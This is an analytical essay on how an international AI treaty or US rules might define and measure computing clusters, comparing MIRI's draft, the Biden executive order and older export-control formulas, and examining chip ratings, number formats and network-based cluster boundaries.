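Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s mainly to fit their limits on training runs. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do a run that ought to be monitored, but a banned run would be "somewhat impractical". These times are shorter than the 18 days and five years in the first section because Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% of peak performance.

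Scher and colleagues also considered that very few individuals have more than 16 H100s, so a lower threshold would begin to affect hobbyists. They think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen is already well inside the difficult range, and they chose it partly because a lower threshold looked even less feasible to enforce.

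Scher and colleagues don't treat the number as final. In a footnote to *Article II*, they note that it is twice the limit that Yudkowsky and Soares called clearly safe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later limit. Under their draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

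An obvious objection is that 16 is far too low. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to do a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 40,000 Rubin chips can do in 90 days. Companies have already done runs of about that size without causing a catastrophe, so it might seem safe to exempt clusters several times larger than 16 H100s.

Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given level of ability. This really defends the ban at 10^24 FLOP. If that ban is right, the threshold for clusters can't rise much, because 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. Someone who thinks a threshold of 16 is absurd should probably argue for a higher limit on training runs, which would allow a higher threshold for clusters.

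### Where the factor of 6,000 comes from

The order's capacity threshold is 10^20 operations per second, about 6,300 times MIRI's threshold of about 1.6 × 10^16. Most of the difference comes from the two texts' different purposes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly says that policymakers use thresholds for models to match a policy's scope to its purpose.

The factor of 6,300 has two parts. The order required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and MIRI would ban runs above 10^24, so MIRI is concerned with runs 100 times smaller. The other part is the time that a cluster just below the line would need to do such a run. At peak speed, that is

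- under the order, 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, and
- under MIRI's draft, 10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

The second time is 63 times as long as the first, and 100 × 63 = 6,300.

This threshold would leave a serious loophole in a ban. A state could keep its clusters slightly below the threshold, declare nothing, and finish a forbidden run in about twelve days at peak speed, or within a month at realistic speeds. The gap was tolerable in the order because developers had to report large models separately, whatever cluster they used. If a cluster went unreported, the government lost some information about American industry and could ask for it later.

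If Commerce had set its threshold at 16 H100s, it would have received regular reports from university labs and small companies across the country, most of them useless for its purpose. MIRI accepts that burden, and much more, because it thinks a single secret project could lead to human extinction. People who think the risk is much lower will find the 16-chip threshold hard to justify, however well it fits the rest of the draft.

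Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty could start with the largest sites, covering data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The first step's threshold is almost exactly the capacity in the executive order. They worry that a slower schedule would give states more time to hide chips. But a treaty that stopped at one of these steps could be a compromise between a reporting rule and a ban.

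The definition of a cluster matters much more when the threshold is high. If the limit were 16 instead of 10,000, the treaty would cover all four buildings on the site in the first section however it grouped them, and disputes about the boundary would affect only the paperwork.

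## Measuring a cluster's capacity in peak operations per second

The executive order, the Commerce rule and MIRI's draft all state their thresholds as a computing rate, so anyone who declares a cluster has to turn a list of chips into one number. The calculation is a sum. For each type of chip, multiply the number of chips by the most operations that one of them can perform per second, then add up the results:

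capacity = (number of type A × peak rate of type A) + (number of type B × peak rate of type B) + …

For example, xAI has a cluster in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 of the older A100s, according to Globaia (2026), a website that republishes data from Epoch AI. An H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an A100 can perform 312 trillion, so the capacity is

(11,000 × 990 + 1,448 × 312) × 10^12 ≈ 1.13 × 10^19 operations per second.

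That is 11% of the order's threshold. The A100s make up 12% of the chips but only 4% of the capacity.

The sum is accurate only if the list of chips is accurate. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* cut the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while the estimate of the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had assumed about 101,000 chips of a single type, and now lists about 173,000 chips of four types, most of them slower. A declaration therefore has to give the number of chips of each type, because an outsider who has to guess the types can be wrong by nearly half.

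### Number formats and sparsity

A chip has several peak rates, because it calculates faster with shorter numbers. Pilz and colleagues compare the choice of number length to writing an amount as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The short version is less exact but takes less memory and work. Developers trained AI models mostly with 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16 bits late in that decade, and have since been moving to 8. In the *Methodology* for its data center estimates, Epoch AI writes that, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

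The H100 doubles its speed when the numbers are half as long. Its advertised 8-bit rate is twice as high again, because Nvidia usually quotes rates with sparsity. So the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second could mean any of these:

- 10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits,
- 10^20 ÷ (1,979 × 10^12) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, or
- 10^20 ÷ (3,958 × 10^12) ≈ 25,300 H100s at 8 bits with sparsity.

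The last figure is the least useful, since the largest training runs generally don't use sparsity.

The choice of format matters even more for Nvidia's newer Rubin chip. At its 16-bit rate of 4,000 trillion operations per second, 25,000 chips reach the threshold, but at its 8-bit rate, about 5,700 are enough. The 8-bit rate is more than four times as high because Nvidia has devoted much more of the chip to short formats.

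Other chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16. Frontier, a US government supercomputer, has 37,632 AMD MI250X chips, and Epoch AI lists its peak as about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second at both precisions. Frontier is therefore equivalent to about 14,600 H100s at the H100's 16-bit rate, but only 7,283 at the 8-bit rate. Epoch AI accordingly warns that an H100-equivalent is not a well-defined unit and gives only a sense of a machine's size, especially for machines built before about 2021.

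A treaty therefore has to name a number format. Pilz and colleagues used 16 bits to study trends, partly because 92% of the systems they analyzed supported it and partly because 8-bit rates would have overstated the practical performance of machines from the early 2020s, when few developers trained at 8 bits. But to decide which systems to include in their dataset, they used the highest of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit rates. That seems the better model for a treaty, because an operator who trains at 8 bits should not be able to declare a cluster at its slower 16-bit rate. The drafters would have to list the eligible formats and revise the list when developers learn to train with shorter ones.

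They would also have to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia sells a module called the GB200 that contains two B200 chips, and Epoch AI has found that people in the industry often write "GB200" when they mean a single B200. Suppose a state declares 15,000 GB200s. Their 8-bit capacity is about 7.5 × 10^19 operations per second if they are single chips, which is below the order's threshold, and about 1.5 × 10^20 if they are modules, which is above it.

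### Total Processing Performance

MIRI's draft also states its limit in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls that tries to make the number format irrelevant. It multiplies a chip's rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. For an H100, that is

990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16 bits, and
1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits.

The two results are practically the same because the H100 performs exactly twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits. For chips that don't follow this pattern, the result depends on the number format.

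| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 383 | 6,130 | 3,060 |
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,979 | 15,840 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | about 17,500 | 64,000 | about 140,000 |

The difference affects who has duties under MIRI's draft. *Article II* sets the limit at 253,440 TPP but does not say which format to use for a chip that supports several. A cluster needs four Rubin chips to exceed the limit at 16 bits, but only two at 8 bits. Using the highest TPP that a chip reaches in any format would remove the ambiguity, but it would also make the limit stricter for new chips than readers would expect from the figure of 16 H100s.

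Very short number formats cause a different problem. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers, a chip that runs 4-bit operations four times as fast as 16-bit ones could finish a training run in a quarter of the time with no increase in its TPP. *Article II* has a rule that avoids this problem when counting the total operations in a training run, but no such rule for a cluster's capacity. For a training run, it uses either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by using shorter numbers.

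TPP can also overstate a chip's usefulness for training. A chip designed to answer users' questions, which often requires only 4-bit numbers, might have little ability to calculate with longer ones. Its TPP could be high even though it couldn't train a large model efficiently.

Neither TPP nor a plain rate measures memory. Nvidia designed the H20 to meet US limits on the speed of chips exported to China. It has less than a sixth of the H100's speed but more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. Globaia lists an Alibaba site in Zhangbei with 213,211 H20s, which count as only 31,885 H100-equivalents. It would take 108 H20s to exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft by speed, but only 14 by the draft's memory test. Running a finished model to answer questions depends heavily on memory, so a treaty that measured only arithmetic would greatly underrate the Alibaba site's capacity to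 do this.

A treaty also needs a rule for which processors count as AI chips. Pilz and colleagues checked chips that weren't on their reference list for low-precision number formats, dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. Drafters could borrow the technical criteria but should leave out the training record, because a new chip doesn't have one.

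### Peak and achieved speed

At 40% of peak, which Pilz and colleagues also assume for training, a cluster of 101,000 H100s with a peak of 10^20 operations per second achieves about 4 × 10^19. A treaty with a threshold of 10^20 *achieved* operations per second would cover only clusters of about 250,000 H100s or more.

An achieved rate is a better measure of what a cluster can do, but a bad basis for legal duties, because it depends on the software, the model and the skill of the operator's engineers. A cluster of 250,000 H100s running at 35% of its peak performs 8.7 × 10^19 operations per second. If better software raises its rate to 45% of peak, the cluster passes 10^20 without any change to the hardware. An operator could also lower the achieved rate on purpose.

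An inspector can calculate a cluster's peak from an inventory and a table of chip ratings, even when the machines are switched off. The result stays the same until somebody adds or removes chips. Drafters can allow for the gap between peak and achieved speed when they choose the threshold. For example, if they want to cover clusters that achieve 10^20 operations per second, and assume that clusters achieve 40% of their peak, they can set the threshold at a peak of 2.5 × 10^20.

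A manufacturer that wanted to help its government might understate its chips' ratings, so the treaty body should probably keep its own list of ratings and test samples of each type of chip. Inspectors could run such a test themselves, which they could hardly do with an entire cluster. Operators may also say that they have slowed their chips down with a software setting. Unless the change is permanent, counting the full rate is safer.

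Epoch AI notes that some clusters lack the network for the most demanding AI work. The sum also counts these clusters in full, so a definition still needs a separate network test.

### Thresholds from 16 chips to 100,000

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four leave the thresholds open, and one limits only the total computation in a training run. The other three limit both that total and the rate of computation: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last two each propose two rates, a lower one above which a cluster needs a license and a higher one above which it is forbidden.

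| Proposal | Above the threshold | Operations per second | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Monitoring | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | Defined at 16 bits |
| *A Narrow Path* | License | 10^17 | 101 | 51 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | License | 10^18 | 1,010 | 505 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | 10^19 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban | 10^20 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
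| Executive order and Commerce rule | Report | 10^20 | 101,000 | 50,500 |

An American company would have had to report a cluster with a peak rate of 10^20 operations per second, and Aguirre's proposal would make the same cluster illegal. Miotti and Aguirre disagree more about clusters than about models. Both would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. The largest cluster Miotti would allow would take 10^8 seconds at peak speed, or more than three years, to reach that limit. The largest Aguirre would allow would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, so his limit on clusters gives much less protection against a secret run.

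Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities with about 10,000 H100s, because other buildings of that size rarely need such large cooling equipment. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with all their equipment. These estimates are rough and rest largely on one public study, in which a computer program tested on a small sample found all the data centers above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. But if the estimates are roughly right, a state could hide a cluster just above either licensing threshold, and inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of chip sales, to find it.

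### How a fixed number ages

When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, probably no cluster reached its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. According to Epoch AI, the first site with 100,000 H100-equivalents was Colossus, in September 2024. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading machines grew 2.5-fold per year. At that rate, the largest cluster eleven months before Colossus would have had about 43,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than half the threshold at 16 bits and somewhat below it at 8 bits. The 8-bit result is less certain because the gap is small and public data from 2023 are patchy.

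By June 2026, Epoch AI's table had 25 sites above 101,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch later cut its estimates for two of them, the Alibaba site and one at Lake Mariner in New York, to below that threshold, which left 23. Lake Mariner has since grown to 293,000, and two Meta sites, in Aiken and Los Lunas, have also passed the threshold. The total is now at least 26, and probably more than 30 if it includes the sites that were due to open over the summer.

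| Date | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Sites above 10^20 at 16 bits | 10^20 as a share of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | about 43,000 (from the trend) | probably 0 | 235% |
| September 2024 | 100,000 | 0 or 1 | 101% |
| June 2026 | 760,000 | about 23 | 13% |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | at least 26 | 7% |

(Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents at 8 bits. The conversion to 16 bits works for most of the chips in these sites because, like the H100, they run twice as fast at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the threshold is 50,500 H100-equivalents, and more than 30 sites had passed it by June.)

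These counts may overstate the number of clusters above the threshold, because they count sites, and a site may contain two or more separate clusters that each fall below it. But the counts also leave out some sites, since Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are presumably small, but some are not. A few dozen clusters is a reasonable guess for the whole world.

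The largest site's peak capacity has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened, and it will keep rising. Pilz and colleagues measured a slower doubling time of nine months and projected that the leading machine would reach 2 × 10^22 operations per second by June 2030, which is 200 times the order's threshold of 10^20. Smaller operators are also catching up with the old record. A company can now reach 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision with about 20,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Meta's site in Aiken alone has 58,300.

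### Fixed, indexed and updated thresholds

Whether this ageing is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. The Commerce Department wanted to know about the few companies with the most powerful hardware, and a threshold that covers dozens of sites no longer singles them out. In its Federal Register notice, the department predicted that more companies would exceed the threshold and suggested that updates might keep their number down, so it evidently expected to raise the threshold.

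If a treaty aims to prevent a particular danger, growth in the number of covered sites is no reason to raise the threshold. A cluster that could train a dangerous model in 2024 can still do so in 2026, however many larger ones exist. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that such a threshold must fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. A fixed threshold can therefore become too low for a reporting rule and too high for a ban over the same period.

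The threshold could instead be a percentage of the largest cluster's capacity. Pilz and colleagues did this for their dataset, which included a system if it had at least 1% of the capacity of the largest system known when it began operating. For systems after 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) replaces this moving threshold with a fixed one of 1,000 H100s, which was 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. If the threshold had kept moving, it would now be almost 15,000 H100s.

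An index needs no meetings and keeps the number of covered sites manageable, but for a treaty on dangerous AI, it raises the threshold when it should fall. A cluster of 10,000 H100s was 5% of the size of the largest in March 2025 and is 0.7% now. If the treaty applied the 1% test every year, it would no longer cover this cluster, even though better algorithms have made the cluster more useful. Applying the test only once, when a cluster opens, avoids this but gives two identical clusters different duties if one is a year older. With an index, a company can also exempt its smaller competitors by building a giant site. An index also requires knowing the size of the largest cluster, which a state may be hiding.

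Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the capacity that the largest training runs required. Clusters with a tenth of the leader's capacity could therefore have done those runs, so a threshold indexed at much more than 10% of the leader's capacity would have missed some clusters capable of them.

The other option is to let a committee or agency change the threshold, as both Biden's order and MIRI's draft do. Experts can consider developments that no simple formula captures, such as new algorithms, a new number format or a way to train over slow networks. They can also raise or lower the threshold.

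But a committee can be slow, or companies and governments that want a higher limit can pressure its members. The Commerce Department was still proposing 10^20 almost a year after the order. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could let an emergency change lapse. Frequent changes would also be hard on operators, who plan large sites years ahead, because a site that was below the threshold when construction began could be above it by the time it was finished.

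A fixed number with regular reviews is probably the most workable of these options for a treaty, as long as the old number stays in force when members can't agree on a new one. Governments could then plan around a known threshold. An index seems better suited to statistics, or to a rule meant only to identify the industry's leaders.

All of these methods are open to the objection that computing power is a poor measure of risk. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds may miss highly capable models and burden open-source projects. The executive order partly addressed the first problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than for other models.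 A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed can do 10^23 operations in about three days, yet it has only 1% of the capacity at which the order required a report.

The objection is strongest against a ban, because there the number alone decides what is illegal. It is weaker against a duty to declare, because a declaration shows only that a cluster is large enough for inspectors to ask what it is doing, not that it is dangerous. Inspectors can also count a cluster's chips before anyone trains a model on them, while tests of a model's abilities have to wait until the model exists.

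## Using the network to decide which machines belong together

A cluster's capacity depends on which machines are counted. The executive order and the Commerce rule count machines together if a chain of fast links joins them. But it isn't clear what has to be fast, or whether a link counts when nobody is using it.

### Drawing the cluster as a graph

The rule is easiest to apply as a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them. Each node is a point, and a line joins two points if the link between them is faster than the threshold. A cluster is a connected component, which is a group of points that are all joined to each other, directly or through other points, and to nothing outside the group. Most nodes connect only to switches, so switches have to be points too, even though they add no computing capacity.

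Suppose a company has five halls, P to T, with 3,000 H100s in each and a fast network inside each hall. A treaty covers clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and counts links of more than 300 Gbit/s. Links of 400 Gbit/s join P to Q, Q to R, and S to T. Between R and S there is only a 40 Gbit/s link, which the company uses for backups:

P — Q — R · · · S — T

The solid lines make two clusters, one of 9,000 H100s and one of 6,000, and the treaty covers neither. If the company upgrades the backup link to 400 Gbit/s, all five halls become one cluster of 15,000, which the treaty covers. P and T then count together even though traffic between them has to pass through the other three halls.

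The method is useful for a treaty because it puts every machine in exactly one cluster. Two inspectors with the same wiring plan and threshold will get the same answer, and a computer can calculate it quickly for 100,000 machines. But the method is crude, because a line is either there or not. A single fiber between two halls has the same effect as a thousand, and one cable can change the status of 15,000 chips.

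### Three meanings of "over 100 Gbit/s"

Neither American text says what has to exceed the threshold. The rule in the Federal Register mentions only "data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". The figure could refer to

- a port, the socket for a single link,
- a node's total over all its ports, or
- the narrowest cut between two machines, which is the smallest total capacity of links that someone would have to remove to separate them.

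The narrowest cut equals the highest rate at which the two machines could exchange data if they had the whole network to themselves. (There are looser readings as well. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, summarizes the order's test as 100 Gbit/s of "networking bandwidth", which sounds like a property of the whole cluster.)

The choice of reading can decide whether a site is covered. For example, suppose two halls each hold 60,000 H100s in nodes of eight. Each node has eight 100 Gbit/s ports, or 800 Gbit/s in total, and the network inside each hall can carry all of that traffic. One 100 Gbit/s fiber joins the halls. Under the Commerce rule's thresholds of 300 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second (about 101,000 H100s), the three readings give three different results.

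| Reading | Clusters | Largest cluster | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 15,000 | 8 H100s | No |
| Node's total | 1 | 120,000 H100s | Yes |
| Narrowest cut | 2 | 60,000 H100s | No |

If the test measures bandwidth per port, no link qualifies, so each node is its own cluster. If it measures each node's total bandwidth, every node qualifies, and the test does not exclude the 100 Gbit/s fiber between the halls. If it measures the narrowest cut in the network, the halls are separate clusters, because only 100 Gbit/s can cross between them, while any two nodes in the same hall can exchange 800 Gbit/s. If the company laid three more fibers, the cut would be 400 Gbit/s and the halls would become one cluster.

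The port reading fails badly on the machines that developers now use, though it may be the most natural reading. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues at OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip companies, describes four training clusters. Three of them split each network card's capacity into several slower links.

| Cluster's AI chips | Speed per network card (Gbit/s) | Links per card | Port over 100? | Port over 300? | Card over 300? |
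|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 (A) | 800 | 4 × 200 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia GB200 (B) | 800 | 8 × 100 | No | No | Yes |
| AMD MI355 | 400 | 4 × 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 | 400 | 1 × 400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If link speed is measured per port, only the cluster built from RTX 6000s, which are professional graphics cards, has links fast enough for the Commerce rule. Cluster A, where OpenAI has run training jobs on 75,000 chips, has no links that fast. Cluster B has no links fast enough even for the executive order, because a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s is not "over" 100.

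The engineers had good reasons for this design that were unrelated to regulation. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), a switch with 64 ports at 800 Gbit/s can instead have 512 ports at 100 Gbit/s. Two layers of such switches can connect about 131,000 chips, where the conventional design needs three or four layers. If a link breaks, a card with eight links also loses only an eighth of its network capacity. OpenAI uses the new networking method in all its largest GB200 clusters, including those at Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites.

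The eight links behave much like a single fast one because the software sends the pieces of each message over all of them at once. In tests on cluster B, Araujo and colleagues measured about 770 Gbit/s from one chip to another, 96% of the theoretical maximum. Under a treaty definition based on individual ports, a cluster of 131,000 such chips would count as separate nodes, or as about 1,820 separate racks of 72 chips if the links inside a rack count as data center networking.

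A node's total avoids this mistake, and an inspector can easily read it off the equipment. But it can't show where a cluster ends, because it is a property of each machine, not of the connection between machines. Two data centers full of fast nodes would count as one cluster if any cable ran between them.

A node's total bandwidth can also overstate how much data gets through the rest of the network. In Nvidia's DGX GH200, a 256-chip system, each chip has 3,600 Gbit/s to the first layer of switches. According to figures in *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025), the total capacity between the first and second layers is half the total between the chips and the first layer, or 1,800 Gbit/s per chip.

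The narrowest cut comes closest to what matters for training. If two halls train one model, each can average its own corrections first and then send the other a single full set. For the earlier Llama example, that is 810 gigabytes, or 6,480 gigabits, per step in each direction, however many chips the halls contain. One exchange would take

- 6,480 ÷ 300 ≈ 22 seconds at 300 Gbit/s,
- 6,480 ÷ 100 ≈ 65 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, and
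- 6,480 ÷ 25 ≈ 260 seconds at 25 Gbit/s, the figure in MIRI's draft.

A normal step takes 6.2 seconds, so halls joined at just under 300 Gbit/s would train this model at less than a third of full speed by the plain method. A threshold on the cut therefore corresponds to a physical limit on training speed, which doesn't change if one fast cable is replaced with eight slow ones. However, inspectors need the whole site's wiring plan to calculate the cut.

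### MIRI's sum over all links

MIRI's draft specifies that its 25 Gbit/s threshold applies to the total bandwidth of all the links between servers. An operator can't evade it by splitting links, but the total grows with the number of servers, so enough slow links will exceed the threshold.

How fast the total bandwidth grows with the number of servers depends on how one counts it. If one adds up the cables, 26 servers with one 1 Gbit/s cable each have a total of 26 Gbit/s. If one instead adds up the bandwidth between every pair of servers, n servers that can all reach each other at 1 Gbit/s have a total of n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 Gbit/s. Seven servers then total 21 Gbit/s, which is below the limit, and an eighth raises the total to 28 Gbit/s, which exceeds it. The draft's phrase, "bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", fits either method.

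The sum matters only for machines in different places, because the draft already groups machines that are physically together. If 26 strangers in 26 towns each had one H100 and a 1 Gbit/s internet connection, their machines could exchange data over the internet, and their connections would total 26 Gbit/s. Read literally, the draft would treat the machines as a networked cluster of 26 H100s, which is above the limit of 16.

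Scher and colleagues clearly don't want this, since they chose the figure to leave out ordinary internet connections. That is a good reason to limit each connection, but not the sum. The simplest fix would be to require more than 25 Gbit/s across the narrowest cut between the machines. The 26 strangers would then be excluded, since none of them can send more than 1 Gbit/s. The drafters' separate condition about machines that work together could cover slow connections.

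All three thresholds are low by current standards. A network card in OpenAI's large clusters runs at 800 Gbit/s, which is 32 times MIRI's figure and 8 times the order's. If the Commerce rule applied to each card's total, an operator with such cards would have to give up more than 60% of the bandwidth to avoid the rule, a serious loss for anyone training a large model. If the rule applied to each port instead, the operator of cluster A or B would not have to give up any bandwidth.

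### Composite Theoretical Performance

A graph treats a slow link as no link at all. An older American rule gave partial credit instead. From 1991 to 2006, export officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and controlled the export of those above a certain rating. The formula appears at the end of *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the export regulations, in a version from around 2001 that set the main limit at 6,500 Mtops:

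CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP is the rating of a single processor, with the fastest listed first. C is the discount factor applied to each processor after the first. It was 0.75 for processors that shared memory. For processors connected only by data channels, it was a base value multiplied by a factor k for link speed. The base value was 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th, and 0.30 beyond that. The factor k was the total data rate of all channels connected to the processor, divided by 20 megabytes per second and capped at 1, so CTP used something like a node's total data rate.

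For example, take 64 processors rated at 40 Mtops each, with channels of 10 megabytes per second. The factor k is 0.5, which halves the base values, and the rating is

40 × (1 + 31 × 0.375 + 32 × 0.30) = 889 Mtops.

With channels twice as fast, k is 1 and the rating is 1,738. A plain sum would be 2,560. (For processors above 50 Mtops, the regulations waived the link-speed factor for the second to the twelfth.)

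With partial credit, one faster cable raises the rating a little instead of merging two machines into one. But the formula didn't define where a computer ended. This hardly mattered, because an exporter was selling a particular machine and the sales contract presumably listed its parts. A treaty would have to draw the boundary first and then apply partial credit. Even the old rules had one sharp boundary: officials did not add up processors connected by a local area network, such as the one in an office, or by any link that depended on software.

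The speed factor is also out of date. Twenty megabytes per second is 0.16 Gbit/s, and an 800 Gbit/s network card is 5,000 times as fast. Every modern AI cluster would have a k of 1, so the formula would no longer distinguish a good network from a poor one.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace CTP. The new formula took effect in the United States in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had become hard to calculate and ranked computers badly. It counted arithmetic on short numbers, which could overstate a machine's scientific usefulness by a factor of two. It also rated cheap systems made of ordinary processors as highly as vector supercomputers, specialized machines that the military valued more.

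The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is much simpler. It adds up the peak 64-bit rates of all the processors, each multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others. It no longer includes link speed. The Bureau had considered other formulas, including some that used memory or interconnect bandwidth, but found that all of them raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. A network test could run into the same problems, although the Bureau's discussion is brief and most of its complaints about CTP did not concern links.

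The network still mattered after 2006 because it determined which processors had to be added up. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), exporters had to add up all the nodes in a cluster if they were connected by a manufacturer's proprietary network. If the nodes used a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, the cluster's rating was that of its fastest node.

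The guide's examples show how large the difference could be. A node with four ordinary AMD processors has an APP of 0.00624 trillion weighted operations per second. A cluster of 1,024 such nodes on Ethernet has the same APP. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed on Cray's own network has an APP of 6.39, which is 1,024 times as high and well over the export limit of 0.75.

This made some sense for export controls. The Bureau wanted to restrict machines whose sale it could stop, and anyone could build a cluster from parts on open sale. Chinese groups had already built some of the world's fastest clusters. But the approach had never been a good test of whether a computer is powerful. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, for instance, includes clusters of ordinary workstations in its definition of a high-performance computer.

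APP is still in use, and AMD (2026) publishes values for its server processors, but the guide's approach would work very badly for a treaty on AI. OpenAI's largest clusters run on a form of Ethernet, so a test by network type could rate 131,000 chips as a single node. A treaty should instead measure a network's speed, regardless of its type.

### Networks that join everything

A large AI cluster usually has more than one network. The back-end network carries the traffic between chips during training. Other networks connect the nodes to storage and to users, and a slow management network lets operators restart and repair machines. A rule that counts any link can therefore treat unrelated machines as one cluster.

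Most definitions would not count a management network. If each node has a 1 Gbit/s management port, no two nodes can exchange more than 1 Gbit/s through that network, and neither a port test nor a cut test at 100 Gbit/s would count it. But MIRI's sum would count it once there were 26 nodes.

A bandwidth threshold is harder to apply to storage networks. Suppose two companies rent separate clusters of 60,000 H100s in neighboring buildings, with no link between their back-end networks. Both clusters read training data from the same storage system, and each node has a 200 Gbit/s connection to it. Under a threshold of 100 Gbit/s, the shared storage network would make them count as one cluster of 120,000 H100s. Exempting storage networks would avoid this but create a loophole. An operator could call the link between two halves of a cluster a storage network, and the fiber would carry corrections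 to a model as easily as it carries files.

It seems better to count every network by its capacity, whatever its label, and let operators rebut the result. The companies could show that the storage system has no route from one cluster to the other, or that they have limited the route to a few gigabits per second in a way that inspectors can check. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar limit for another purpose: a group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have an external connection too slow for training but fast enough to answer users' questions. They think this is feasible with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors have physical access.

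### Links that software can switch

Some clusters contain optical switches, which use small mirrors to redirect light from one fiber to another. Google uses them in clusters of its TPU chips. Software can move the mirrors, so the graph can change without anyone moving a cable.

Suppose four blocks of 4,000 H100s each connect to one optical switch, and the treaty covers clusters of more than 10,000 H100s. The switch could join the blocks in pairs, making two clusters of 8,000, which the treaty would not cover, or in a ring, making one cluster of 16,000, which it would.

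The Bureau's 2006 export guide rates a computer with several modes by the mode that gives the highest number, and CTP likewise used the combination of processors with the highest rating. A treaty could sensibly follow this approach by counting the largest cluster that any single setting of the switch can create.

The words "single setting" prevent overcounting. If each block has only one fiber to the optical switch, the switch can join blocks only in pairs, so the largest cluster is 8,000. Counting from a graph of all the possible links would wrongly give 16,000, because the graph combines links from different settings.

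An operator might also connect two halls with ordinary fiber links, disable the ports, and declare two clusters. The export rules look more lenient here, because the guide counts a machine's locked extra capacity only after someone unlocks it. But the guide assumes that only the manufacturer or its agent can do so, whereas a data center operator can enable a port with one command. A treaty could use the same principle and leave out a link only if the operator can't restore it alone, for example because inspectors have sealed the ports or watched a technician remove the equipment. Otherwise, the link should count from the day it can carry data.

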